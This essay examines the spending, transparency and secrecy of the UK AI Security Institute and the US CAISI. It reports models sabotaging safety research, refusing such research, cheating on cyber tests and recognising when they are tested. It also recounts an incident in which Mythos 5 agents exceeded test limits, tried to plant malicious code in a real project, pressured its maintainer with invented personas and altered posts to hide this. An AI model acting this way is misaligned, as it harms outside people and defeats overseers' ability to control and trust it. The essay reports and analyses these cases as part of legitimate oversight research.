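AISI made a related point in July 2026, warning that tests with little computing power can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This could distort decisions about whether to release the model. Readers of an estimate of a model's cyber abilities therefore need to know how much computing power the testers used. AISI wrote that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

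Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a single attempt has a 90% chance of failing. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it takes 22 attempts to bring that chance below 10%. An institute that stopped after one attempt would have a very low cost per model, but it would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model could not complete the attack.

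Testing costs more when testers give a model repeated attempts, and also when they let it work for longer on each attempt, which uses more computing power.

AISI has an interest in telling its funders that good tests are expensive. But outsiders can check this claim without confidential information, because anyone with access to a released model can run a test with a small computing budget and repeat it with a large one.

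### Harms that did not happen

To value a test properly, an auditor would have to know what would have happened without it. If AISI finds a weakness, the company repairs it and no attack takes place, the test may have prevented an attack. But it's also possible that nobody would have attempted one, or that the company's own staff might have found the problem a week later.

One way to justify AISI's budget is to ask how much harm it would have to prevent to cover its cost. DSIT's annual report puts the cost of cyberattacks to the British economy at nearly £15 billion a year. AISI would cover its £60 million cost by preventing 0.4% of that damage, which seems plausible for a body that helps the largest AI companies fix their products. But nobody could detect a change of 0.4% in such a rough estimate. The argument also sets almost no limit on the budget, since £150 million a year would require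 a reduction of only 1%.

The calculation doesn't work for some of the worst risks. AISI may make it less likely that a model will help somebody start an epidemic, but there is no yearly loss from AI-assisted epidemics to compare with its budget. Paying for this work is more like buying insurance, and a year without a disaster doesn't show that the money was wasted or that the amount was right.

An institute's failures are usually easier to see than its successes. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and that the access had helped to identify risks in advance. It also records the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointing out in the Commons that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot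 made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

The complaint is partly unfair to AISI, which can't block a release and which ministers have steered towards security risks. Dodds raised it alongside calls for compulsory vetting of new models, which would give the government more power over companies. But any voter can understand a figure of 3 million images, while the public can't see most of the risks that AISI found in Mythos and Fable. A debate based only on public evidence could easily undervalue AISI. Ministers can also overvalue it, because few people outside government can check a claim that secret work went well.

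The value of a better-informed minister is almost as hard to measure. AISI was founded to keep the government from being surprised, and in November 2026 the public got an unusual view of that work. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote a four-page letter to Burnham, who read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day and then published it. AISI warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Burnham told the committee that this should start a new conversation about AI, and wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on it in 2027.

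The letter clearly informed the prime minister, but it is less clear that it changed what the government will do. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, wrote afterwards that his committee's report on AI safety, published a fortnight earlier, had set out many of the principles that Burnham adopted. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Byrne also reminded Burnham of an existing promise to put AI at the centre of the G20. Because AISI's letter, the committee's report and Burnham's earlier plans all pointed the same way, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

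Before AISI reports to them, officials could write down what they expect to decide, then compare this with what they decide afterwards. This would give some evidence of whether AISI's findings are useful to ministers. If the findings never changed a decision over several years, that would be a reason to doubt their value. The government could keep the record secret and publish only how often decisions had changed. An institute might then feel some pressure to send ministers surprising findings, so someone would also have to check whether the changes were improvements.

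### ARIA's accounts and AISI's

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that funds high-risk research, is a useful comparison because its obligations to the public are nearly the opposite of AISI's. It belonged to the same department as AISI, DSIT, which allocated it £184 million for 2025–26, almost three times as much as AISI received.

ARIA is a separate legal body, so it has its own line in DSIT's budget documents. The February 2026 memorandum budgets £183.7 million for ARIA's capital spending that year, and the annual report shows it spent £152 million. Anyone can see that ARIA spent over £30 million less than planned and ask its managers why, but the same documents don't allow this comparison for AISI. ARIA also publishes its own annual report and accounts.

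Yet the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover ARIA, because ministers wanted it to take risks without the burden of answering requests. British taxpayers can see ARIA's accounts but can't use the Act to demand documents about why it backed a particular project. AISI publishes no separate accounts, but it has to respond to information requests because it is part of a government department, though it may refuse some of them.

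AISI's accounts would show, without anyone having to ask, whether it had spent more on computing and less on staff than it planned. A request for documents might reveal why, unless AISI had legal grounds to refuse it.

AISI has no separate accounts because it has always been part of a larger department. Secrecy is a poor explanation, since an attacker would learn very little from yearly totals for staff, computing, grants and outside contracts. A detailed list of contractors could reveal more about what the institute was worried about, for example if it suddenly hired a laboratory that works on one particular virus. The government could publish the totals without changing AISI's legal status. Officials presumably had to work out many of them in July 2026, when they decided how much money should move with AISI to its new department.

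## What the institutes publish and what obliges them to

Yearly totals for staff and computing would show taxpayers where AISI's money went, but not what its tests found. For that they depend on what AISI chooses to publish, which is quite a lot. Its blog has 23 entries for 2024 and about 40 for the first ten months of 2026, covering test results, research, software and partnerships. AISI could have withheld almost all of this material without breaking any law.

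### Law, promises and custom

An institute may publish something because a law requires it, because someone promised it, or out of habit. The reason matters most when the institute would rather not publish. People can enforce a law through a court or a regulator. Breaking a promise is embarrassing if the promise was clear enough for people to tell it was broken, but an institute can drop a habit without having to explain why.

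The law requires little of AISI, which could meet all its legal duties without ever publishing a test result. No act of Parliament set it up, so none lists the reports it must produce. It has only the ordinary duties of a government department, which must present accounts to Parliament and answer freedom of information requests. The Freedom of Information Act also requires public bodies to keep a "publication scheme", a commitment to release routine information, such as budgets and policies, without waiting for a request.

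CAISI is in much the same position. The commerce secretary's 2025 statement assigned it tests to run but did not require it to publish the results. The European Union goes slightly further, because its AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The list does not include what the Commission found when it tested them.

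AISI's promises are broader than its legal duties but much vaguer. In the institute's founding paper, which ministers presented to Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AISI would "make its work available to the world". Later in the paper, the department said only that AISI would "appropriately share its findings" with various groups, listing the public last. Three months later, in February 2024, AISI said it would withhold the details of its methods and promised "a select portion" of its results. By November, AISI explained that it could not release everything because its results "often contain sensitive material".

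A promise to publish a select portion would be hard to break, since publishing one report in forty would satisfy it. Outsiders could hold AISI to a promise only if it included a deadline or a number. For example, AISI could commit to announcing every completed test within six months and giving a reason whenever it withholds the results.

Ministers have made promises too. After the institute changed its name in 2025, Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to "continue to update both Houses" of Parliament on its work. Kyle has since left the post and the government has disbanded the department, so it isn't clear who, if anyone, is now responsible for keeping that promise. Similarly, the government's website now labels the founding paper as the work of the previous Conservative government.

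Most of what AISI publishes is a matter of custom. At first it issued numbered progress reports. *Fourth progress report* came out in May 2024, and AISI's blog has no fifth. AISI published reviews of the year instead, in November 2024 and December 2025. Ending the numbered reports broke no rule, so readers who had relied on them had no grounds for complaint.

Ministers also tend to keep parliamentary committees informed. The science secretary wrote to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about AISI's approach to evaluations a day before AISI posted it, and the committee published the letter (*Correspondence from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). This is useful because the committee can ask questions about a letter, whereas there is no particular forum for questions about a blog post.

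### Reports on named models

AISI's most informative publications report results for named models. The table lists those identifiable from its blog, except its first report on the July 2026 incident.

| Published | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pre-deployment test, with the American institute |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Pre-deployment test, with the American institute |
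| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 | Misaligned behaviour |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview and several other Claude models | Sabotage of safety research |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Cyber abilities |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber abilities, compared with closed models |
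| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Cyber abilities, with CAISI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in simulations |
| October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Behaviour in AISI's own testing incident |

The o1 report set an early pattern. AISI and its American counterpart tested the model before OpenAI released it but published the results about two weeks after the release, too late for readers to object to it.

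For the next eleven months, no title or summary on AISI's blog named a commercial model that it had tested. Then, in the first ten months of 2026, AISI published seven reports that did. It had made no new promise and there was no new law, so this was a change of custom that AISI could reverse just as easily.

The table has some odd gaps. The only Western developers in it are Anthropic and OpenAI, although AISI also announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. None of the 2026 titles concerns a named model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons. AISI had early access to Fable, but no title or summary on the blog mentions it. AISI may have covered these subjects inside longer papers or sent the results only to ministers and the companies, but readers can't tell from the blog.

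Some findings reach the public through the model's developer instead. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 in August 2025 described attacks that AISI had found on the model's safeguards. AISI's blog has no report devoted to GPT-5. In such cases the developer makes the final decision on how to present a government finding about its own product.

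### Anonymous results, papers and software

AISI's first technical results, in May 2024, were much less specific. AISI tested models that were already on the market, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. It declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Withholding the names was stranger than it would have been for unreleased models, because anybody could already use these products.

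The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also leaves out the models' names. It pools two years of evaluations to show how models in general have changed. One finding was that the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. That is encouraging, but a bank choosing between two chatbots would want to know which model took hours to jailbreak.

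AISI's research papers mostly concern general questions about AI. They include a large experiment on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, and work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on how easily an attacker can corrupt a model's training data. Other scientists can criticise these papers as they would any others. The papers are probably the part of AISI's work that outsiders can examine most thoroughly, although they provide little evidence of whether AISI tests new models well.

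AISI also gives away software. It released its testing tool, Inspect, in spring 2024 and later added dozens of ready-made tests, parts of its own engineering systems and a toolkit for isolating AI agents from other computers. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, said "I have cleared" Inspect for release. So at least at that time, publishing even testing software was a minister's decision.

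This record doesn't fit well with AISI's 2024 statement that it keeps its methods confidential. AISI has since published papers on how to run evaluations, analyse the results and decide how much computing power to allow. In February 2026 it even described an automated technique for attacking the best-defended models. AISI seems to have decided that keeping particular test questions secret is more useful than keeping its methods secret in general. That distinction is sensible, but AISI has never replaced the 2024 statement with a clear rule about which methods it withholds.

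### Completed and published evaluations at CAISI

The total of more than 40 that NIST announced in May 2026 counts the evaluations CAISI had completed, not the reports it had published. Its published reports by then included the two joint reports from 2024 and a 2025 assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out two months later, so it can't have been part of that total.

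Several other reports may have been published, but even ten would have left three quarters of the evaluations without one. The government has since stopped CAISI from publishing its research, so the gap is likely to grow.

AISI has a similar gap, although it publishes more. By the end of March 2026, it had tested more than 30 models, and the titles and summaries on its blog had named five of them. AISI's papers may discuss others, but a taxpayer would have to check each one to find out. Neither institute publishes a simple list showing which completed tests led to a public report.

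### Five layers of disclosure

An institute can be open about its budget and secretive about its results, or the reverse, so it helps to compare these publications on five separate layers of disclosure rather than on transparency in general.

| Layer | What the institute makes public | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Budget and actual costs, by type | Whether the money went where the institute planned |
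| Method | Test design, scoring rules and computing limits | Whether the test could support the conclusion |
| Pooled findings | Results for many models, without names | Whether the general trend agrees with other evidence |
| Findings on a named model | Results for an identified product | Whether independent tests of that product agree |
| Raw tests and transcripts | Exact tasks, and full records of what the model did | Whether the institute scored and described the runs correctly |

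An institute doesn't have to disclose the layers in this order. It could name a model and give its score without explaining the test, but readers would learn very little from the score. A pooled result with a detailed method can be easier to check.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* belongs in the layer of pooled findings, with some information about method. Readers can judge whether its trends look plausible, and researchers can run similar tests on a series of released models to see if the results move in the same direction. But outsiders can't check an individual result, because they don't know which model produced it. This anonymity also spares any company with unusually weak safeguards from embarrassment.

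AISI's April 2026 report on sabotage gives findings on named models and also describes the method. AISI tested whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would undermine AI safety research. In one kind of test, it gave the model work in which an attempt at sabotage was already under way. AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

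Readers need to know the method to interpret these numbers. If AISI had given each model 100 such tasks, the difference between 7% and 3% would be seven cases against three, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, it would be seventy against thirty, which would almost certainly not be luck. AISI urged caution for other reasons, including that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

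Naming the models also lets readers follow a problem over time. AISI described earlier work on the same question in *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a technical report on these methods by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. In the April report, such refusals had almost disappeared from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anyone who depends on these models for safety research can see that refusals have become rarer and which models continued sabotage. A report that pooled the results could have shown that some models continued sabotage, but not which ones.

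Neither report covers the raw transcripts, where some of the most serious mistakes would be visible. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. A score doesn't show whether the model broke into the simulated network or found a shortcut the testers hadn't intended, so somebody has to read the transcript to find out. AISI publishes software that helps evaluators do this, but outsiders rarely have access to AISI's own transcripts.

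Publishing the transcripts in full would often be a bad idea, because they can contain working attacks as well as the test tasks. An outside reviewer could instead check a random sample and report how often AISI's description of a run matched what happened in it. This would avoid most of the risk.

### How AISI reported its own testing incident

AISI's fullest disclosure about any of its tests concerns one that went wrong. In July 2026, it was comparing two simulated networks it used to measure models' cyber abilities. It ran seven models through them 122 times in total, with the companies' cyber safeguards switched off and internet access available. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

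They found that an agent running Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

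AISI published an account of the incident on 4 August, a week after it was discovered, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By then AISI had told GitHub, which hosted the project, worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had approached, and contacted other affected parties. AISI's *Incident Report* says it published the account so that other organisations could learn from the experience. The report cites no legal duty to publish.

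The people with the strongest claim to an explanation therefore heard about the incident before the general public did. The account doesn't mention Parliament, so it is unclear whether MPs also heard early.

The account was precise enough for readers to do their own calculations. Agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). AISI could have written only that "a small number" of runs had gone wrong with "some models", as it might have in a pooled report.

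It also published a 35-page technical report, which Out-Law, a legal news service, summarised. In the report, AISI admitted several mistakes. It had mistakenly told some agents, in effect, that the task had no permitted solution. It had never told them what they must not do on the internet. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider. Its monitoring caught the problem only after the fact. These admissions make it unlikely that the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools, as Out-Law says some commentators suspected.

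The account is less convincing where AISI assesses itself. AISI wrote that it had uncovered the behaviour "in a controlled evaluation" and "through our own procedures". But the behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and reached real people over the open internet. AISI also conceded in the account that the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow, and had depended on people being careful.

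AISI then searched old transcripts for earlier incidents it might have missed. It had covered about 40,000 transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such searches are an important part of self-reporting, because an institute that missed one incident for three days could have missed another completely.

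On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It had left open in August whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were real, and it returned to that question on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation. The model often reasoned that the people were part of the exercise, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

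Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. It covered the main transcript in detail, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, so the company evidently had access to the raw records. The public had AISI's and Anthropic's descriptions of those records. Hardly anyone else could repeat the experiment, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and AISI tested it with safeguards disabled.

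AISI reported this incident well, but the circumstances made that easier. The agent had left traces on a public website, a maintainer had seen the malicious code, and GitHub had to know, so AISI could not have counted on keeping the incident quiet. A better test of its openness would be a serious failure with no outside witnesses, such as a bug that had made a year of results unreliable. No law requires AISI to publish an account of that either.

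In August AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. METR's review would matter more than another report by AISI, because METR could check AISI's description against the transcripts. The benefit to taxpayers would depend on whether METR could publish its conclusions without AISI's approval.

### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's November 2026 letter to Andy Burnham reached the public much faster than most of AISI's test results. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, dated it Sunday 29 November. Burnham's office put it online the next afternoon, when he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

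AISI warned Burnham that companies were using AI to speed up the development of new models, and said nobody knew how far this would go. Its main conclusion, which it described as highly uncertain, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to Byrne's transcript. AISI also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

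The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the evidence behind these warnings. It mixes in its own opinions and gets the publication date wrong by a day, so its figures need some caution. According to the blog, OpenAI estimates that for each day a researcher works, they now direct almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic says AI leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work, and people look at about 50 of them.

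These numbers describe what happens inside the companies, so outsiders can't verify them, and AISI may not be able to verify all of them. But AISI gives them some of its authority by passing them on to the prime minister. It would help readers to know which figures AISI had checked.

Some of the institutes' findings are about a named model. According to ai-monitor, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier, recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise this. If that is right, it affects how people should read AISI's other reports, because a model that can usually spot a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. More disclosure by the institute would not fix that problem.

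Burnham published the letter for a political reason, to support the case for a G20 agreement on AI as Britain prepared to take over the group's presidency. The government had clearly prepared for the letter's release. The Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) online ten minutes before the letter, and Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) that evening. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on AISI's letter.

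So AISI probably wrote the letter expecting the public to read it. That doesn't make it less accurate, and its warnings were not bland, but it is weak evidence of what AISI tells ministers in private. A letter saying the risks were under control would have been much less useful to a prime minister who wanted an international agreement, and might never have been published.

Transparency, one of the four principles Burnham announced, would require developers to tell governments and the public what they know about risks, and to report incidents rapidly. AISI took a week to publish its own incident in the summer, which compares well with that standard. But the principle applies to companies, and Burnham proposed no equivalent duty for AISI. If Burnham had kept the letter private, the public would have had to learn that it existed and then request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

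## Secrecy owed to the companies whose models are tested

Burnham was free to publish a letter his own officials had written to him. A report on an unreleased model is harder to publish because the testers rely on information that belongs to the company. Freedom of information law has exemptions for commercial material, but the secrecy begins earlier, when a company agrees to hand over a model.

### What the companies want to protect

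A developer's most obvious secret is an unreleased model. Its abilities, release date and even existence would interest competitors and investors. Developers also want to hide how their safeguards work. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credited its work with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to the "non-public tooling and safeguard details" they had provided. A tester who knows how a filter decides what to block can find gaps in it much faster, and so could a criminal. Publishing a gap before the company repairs it helps attackers.

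Most of these secrets expire. A model's existence stops being secret on the day the company releases it, and a weakness matters much less once the company has repaired it. But the design of a safeguard may be worth keeping secret for as long as the company uses it. A company's good reason for keeping a test report confidential can therefore become much weaker within a few months.

Several American officials have questioned giving a government early access to models because foreign spies might target them, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Companies have reason to share that worry, particularly when they have removed a model's safeguards for the test.

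### The agreements that the public can read

The British government has published the full text of at least two memoranda with developers. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed only that their cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind went further five months later, agreeing to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models under DSIT's 36-month *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

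Neither memorandum is legally binding, gives the company a right to review AISI's findings before publication, or obliges AISI to publish any. The Google DeepMind memorandum has rules on handling data, but they concern privacy rather than trade secrets.

Both memoranda allow separate binding agreements, and a company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased product without a confidentiality clause. If AISI has signed such agreements, they probably contain the terms that matter most to taxpayers.

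NIST announced the American agreements in summaries. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reported that the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic covered access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST described the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". It did not say who may check or change a report before publication.

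That omission is important. A clause could reasonably give a company thirty days to point out trade secrets in a draft, but not the power to veto it. Governments could publish either kind of clause without revealing anything about a model.

### The argument from voluntary access

The case for keeping companies' secrets has three premises:

1. Access to unreleased models is voluntary.
2. Companies will grant it only if the institute keeps their secrets.
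3. Confidential testing is better for the public than no testing.

If all three are true, confidentiality serves the taxpayers who can't read the results.

The first premise is true in Britain and the United States only because their governments have chosen it. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and said relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve". Donelan (2024), then science secretary, replied that the government would not rush to legislate before it understood the risks. The next government promised AI legislation when asked in July 2025 about compulsory testing before release, according to Parallel Parliament. By February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw "no reason" to change AISI's design, according to an uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation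 of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The United States has already tried a limited form of compulsion. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes the Biden administration's plan to use a Cold War law to make developers report their safety tests to the government. That is weaker than making them hand over a model, but it shows that a government can demand information about testing.

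A legal power to demand access would weaken the second premise, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. There would still be a case for protecting trade secrets, and even the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to respect them when it uses its power to demand access. The main difference is who decides what stays secret. When access is voluntary, a company can insist on more secrecy than it needs, and the institute has to accept this or risk losing access to the model.

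Compulsion has drawbacks too. An official can order a company to supply a model, but making its engineers helpful is much harder, and AISI says it benefited from unusually deep cooperation. A company could also avoid a national law by releasing its product elsewhere. Developers have sometimes released new models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases by four companies.

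Some evidence suggests that goodwill has worked better than law so far. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, while European officials were reportedly frustrated about their own access, according to Captain Compliance's *Governments want access before AI launches*, which relayed a Politico story. The comparison is a little unfair, because the European Commission's enforcement powers over such models were not due to start until August 2026.

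The second premise also overstates how secretive the companies are. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced on Google DeepMind's website, in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, that AISI had been testing the company's most capable models since November 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published accounts of their work with AISI and CAISI. These companies evidently don't mind the public knowing that government testers examine their products.

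The tests give companies free help from specialists and let them tell customers that a government has looked at the model. Voluntary testing may also make compulsory testing seem less necessary. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies. Given these benefits, a company is unlikely to withdraw because of one unflattering paragraph.

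Keeping companies' secrets does not guarantee an institute access to their models. In September 2026 the White House, rather than any company, interrupted AISI's supply of new American models.

The third premise is probably true, since a repaired weakness protects people whether or not they hear about it. But there are usually options between total secrecy and no testing. An institute could keep a safeguard's design confidential and still disclose that it tested the model, or that the company refused. The argument justifies keeping even that secret only if disclosing it would deter companies from cooperating.

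### The disputed promise at Bletchley Park

The British government has been reluctant to disclose even which companies cooperate. Its reluctance first caused problems in 2024, during a dispute over what the companies had promised at the Bletchley Park summit.

According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), nine developers agreed to work with governments on "pre-deployment testing" of their models "for the most extreme risks". Michelle Donelan called this a "landmark agreement" when she gave evidence to MPs. But the wording included no deadline and no commitment to give every government every model. A company that worked only with the American institute could have claimed to be keeping its promise.

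In February 2024 AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the trade body techUK, named Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies involved. Two months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed tests before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models. These accounts conflict over Anthropic, unless techUK used "pre-deployment" loosely.

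Donelan left the question unresolved when MPs asked her in the Commons which models AISI would test. In May 2024 the committee said it was concerned, but qualified this with "if true". It asked the government to name the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also wanted ministers to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons.

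The government replied in January 2025, after an election had changed the ruling party. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that AISI was working with several developers, but that the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. More than a year after the landmark agreement, AISI was still trying to secure access agreements with frontier developers, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, from another firm.

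So the public never found out whether any company had broken its word. The government's silence may have been unfair to the companies as well as to taxpayers. If Anthropic had been cooperating in April 2024, the silence left it under suspicion for something it hadn't done.

Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to refuse to take part. Suppose that AISI works with five companies and finds ten serious weaknesses a year in each one's models. If naming the companies that refuse would drive one of the five away, openness would lead to ten fewer repairs a year. But if secrecy lets two companies refuse without anyone noticing, it would lead to twenty fewer. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the institutes has the evidence to replace them with real ones. But a government that defends secrecy because openness might drive companies away should also consider how many refuse because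 nobody will find out.

### The minister's answer in January 2026

The question came up again in January 2026, when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their most recent models before release. The MP took it as given that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". Parallel Parliament records him as adding that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

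The question was about access before "public release", so answering yes would not have revealed a secret product. Competitors would have learned that a company had cooperated with a government institute, but several companies were already advertising their cooperation. Answering no would have been more damaging because it would have identified a company that had not given AISI access. The minister's answer therefore protected companies that refused as well as those that cooperated.

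There is a respectable argument for such an answer. If ministers confirm access whenever a company has granted it and decline to comment whenever it hasn't, everyone will know that a refusal to comment means the company hasn't granted access. A government that wants to protect any of this information therefore has to give the same reply every time.

But six weeks after declining to say who had given AISI access, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this access was "unparalleled globally", and used it as a reason not to reform the institute. In March Narayan named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had dealt with weaknesses AISI found before release. Westminster Brief reports that in May a minister told the Commons that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. "Engaged with" may mean less than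 "tested", but if the claim is accurate, it is hard to see what harm publishing a list of the companies would do.

The minister told Parliament that AISI's access was unparalleled but did not give the supporting facts. MPs who doubted the claim had no list of models to check it against, and might have learned more from the companies' websites.

The total number of models tested was hardly more informative. In October 2025 Narayan said AISI had tested "over 30" models since its foundation, according to Parallel Parliament. DSIT's annual report the following July also gave a figure of more than 30, so readers could not tell how many models AISI had tested in between.

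Before a model is released, AISI can reasonably keep a test secret, because confirming it could reveal a new product. After release, AISI could publish the model's name, whether it had access beforehand and for how long. A company that refused access could explain why. It might have a good reason, such as having made only a small change to a model that AISI had already tested.

The European Medicines Agency handles drug companies' trade secrets, but it publishes an assessment of each medicine it approves or rejects, after removing the commercially confidential parts. At the human rights committee, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, and Narayan answered that AI was more like the internet. Medicines are a useful comparison for confidentiality, whether or not AI should also need approval.

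### The announcement that disappeared

The American government has gone further and removed information it had already published. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the afternoon of 11 May, the link to the announcement on the department's website led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", according to a Reuters story by Rozen. The link later led to CAISI's general website.

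Rozen could not establish why the page was deleted. Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond, and the three companies did not comment. The Next Web noted that CAISI's website lacked the specifics of the deleted page. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published some weeks later, still described the removal as "without explanation".

The Next Web suggested that people would read the deletion as a sign of disagreement inside the government. That is speculation, and the site also pointed out that a missing page didn't mean the testing had stopped. Commercial confidentiality is an unlikely explanation, because the announcement had no trade secrets, the companies' names had been in the news for nearly a week, and NIST had emailed a short version to its subscribers.

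The deletion did little to hide the agreements, but it made them harder to examine. The announcement described what the companies had agreed to, so people could compare this with what CAISI later did. Removing it without giving a reason also fails Thompson's test of second-order publicity, since citizens can't judge a decision to withhold information when nobody will explain it.

### Who shapes what the public sees

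Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, but they may be at greater risk of capture because they need the companies' consent to do their main job.

The Lords committee warned about capture in 2024 and asked for stronger governance and transparency at AISI. Donelan replied that everyone joining AISI's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department then managed. That deals with a researcher who owns shares in a developer, but not with an honest researcher who softens a report because the institute needs access to the developer's next model.

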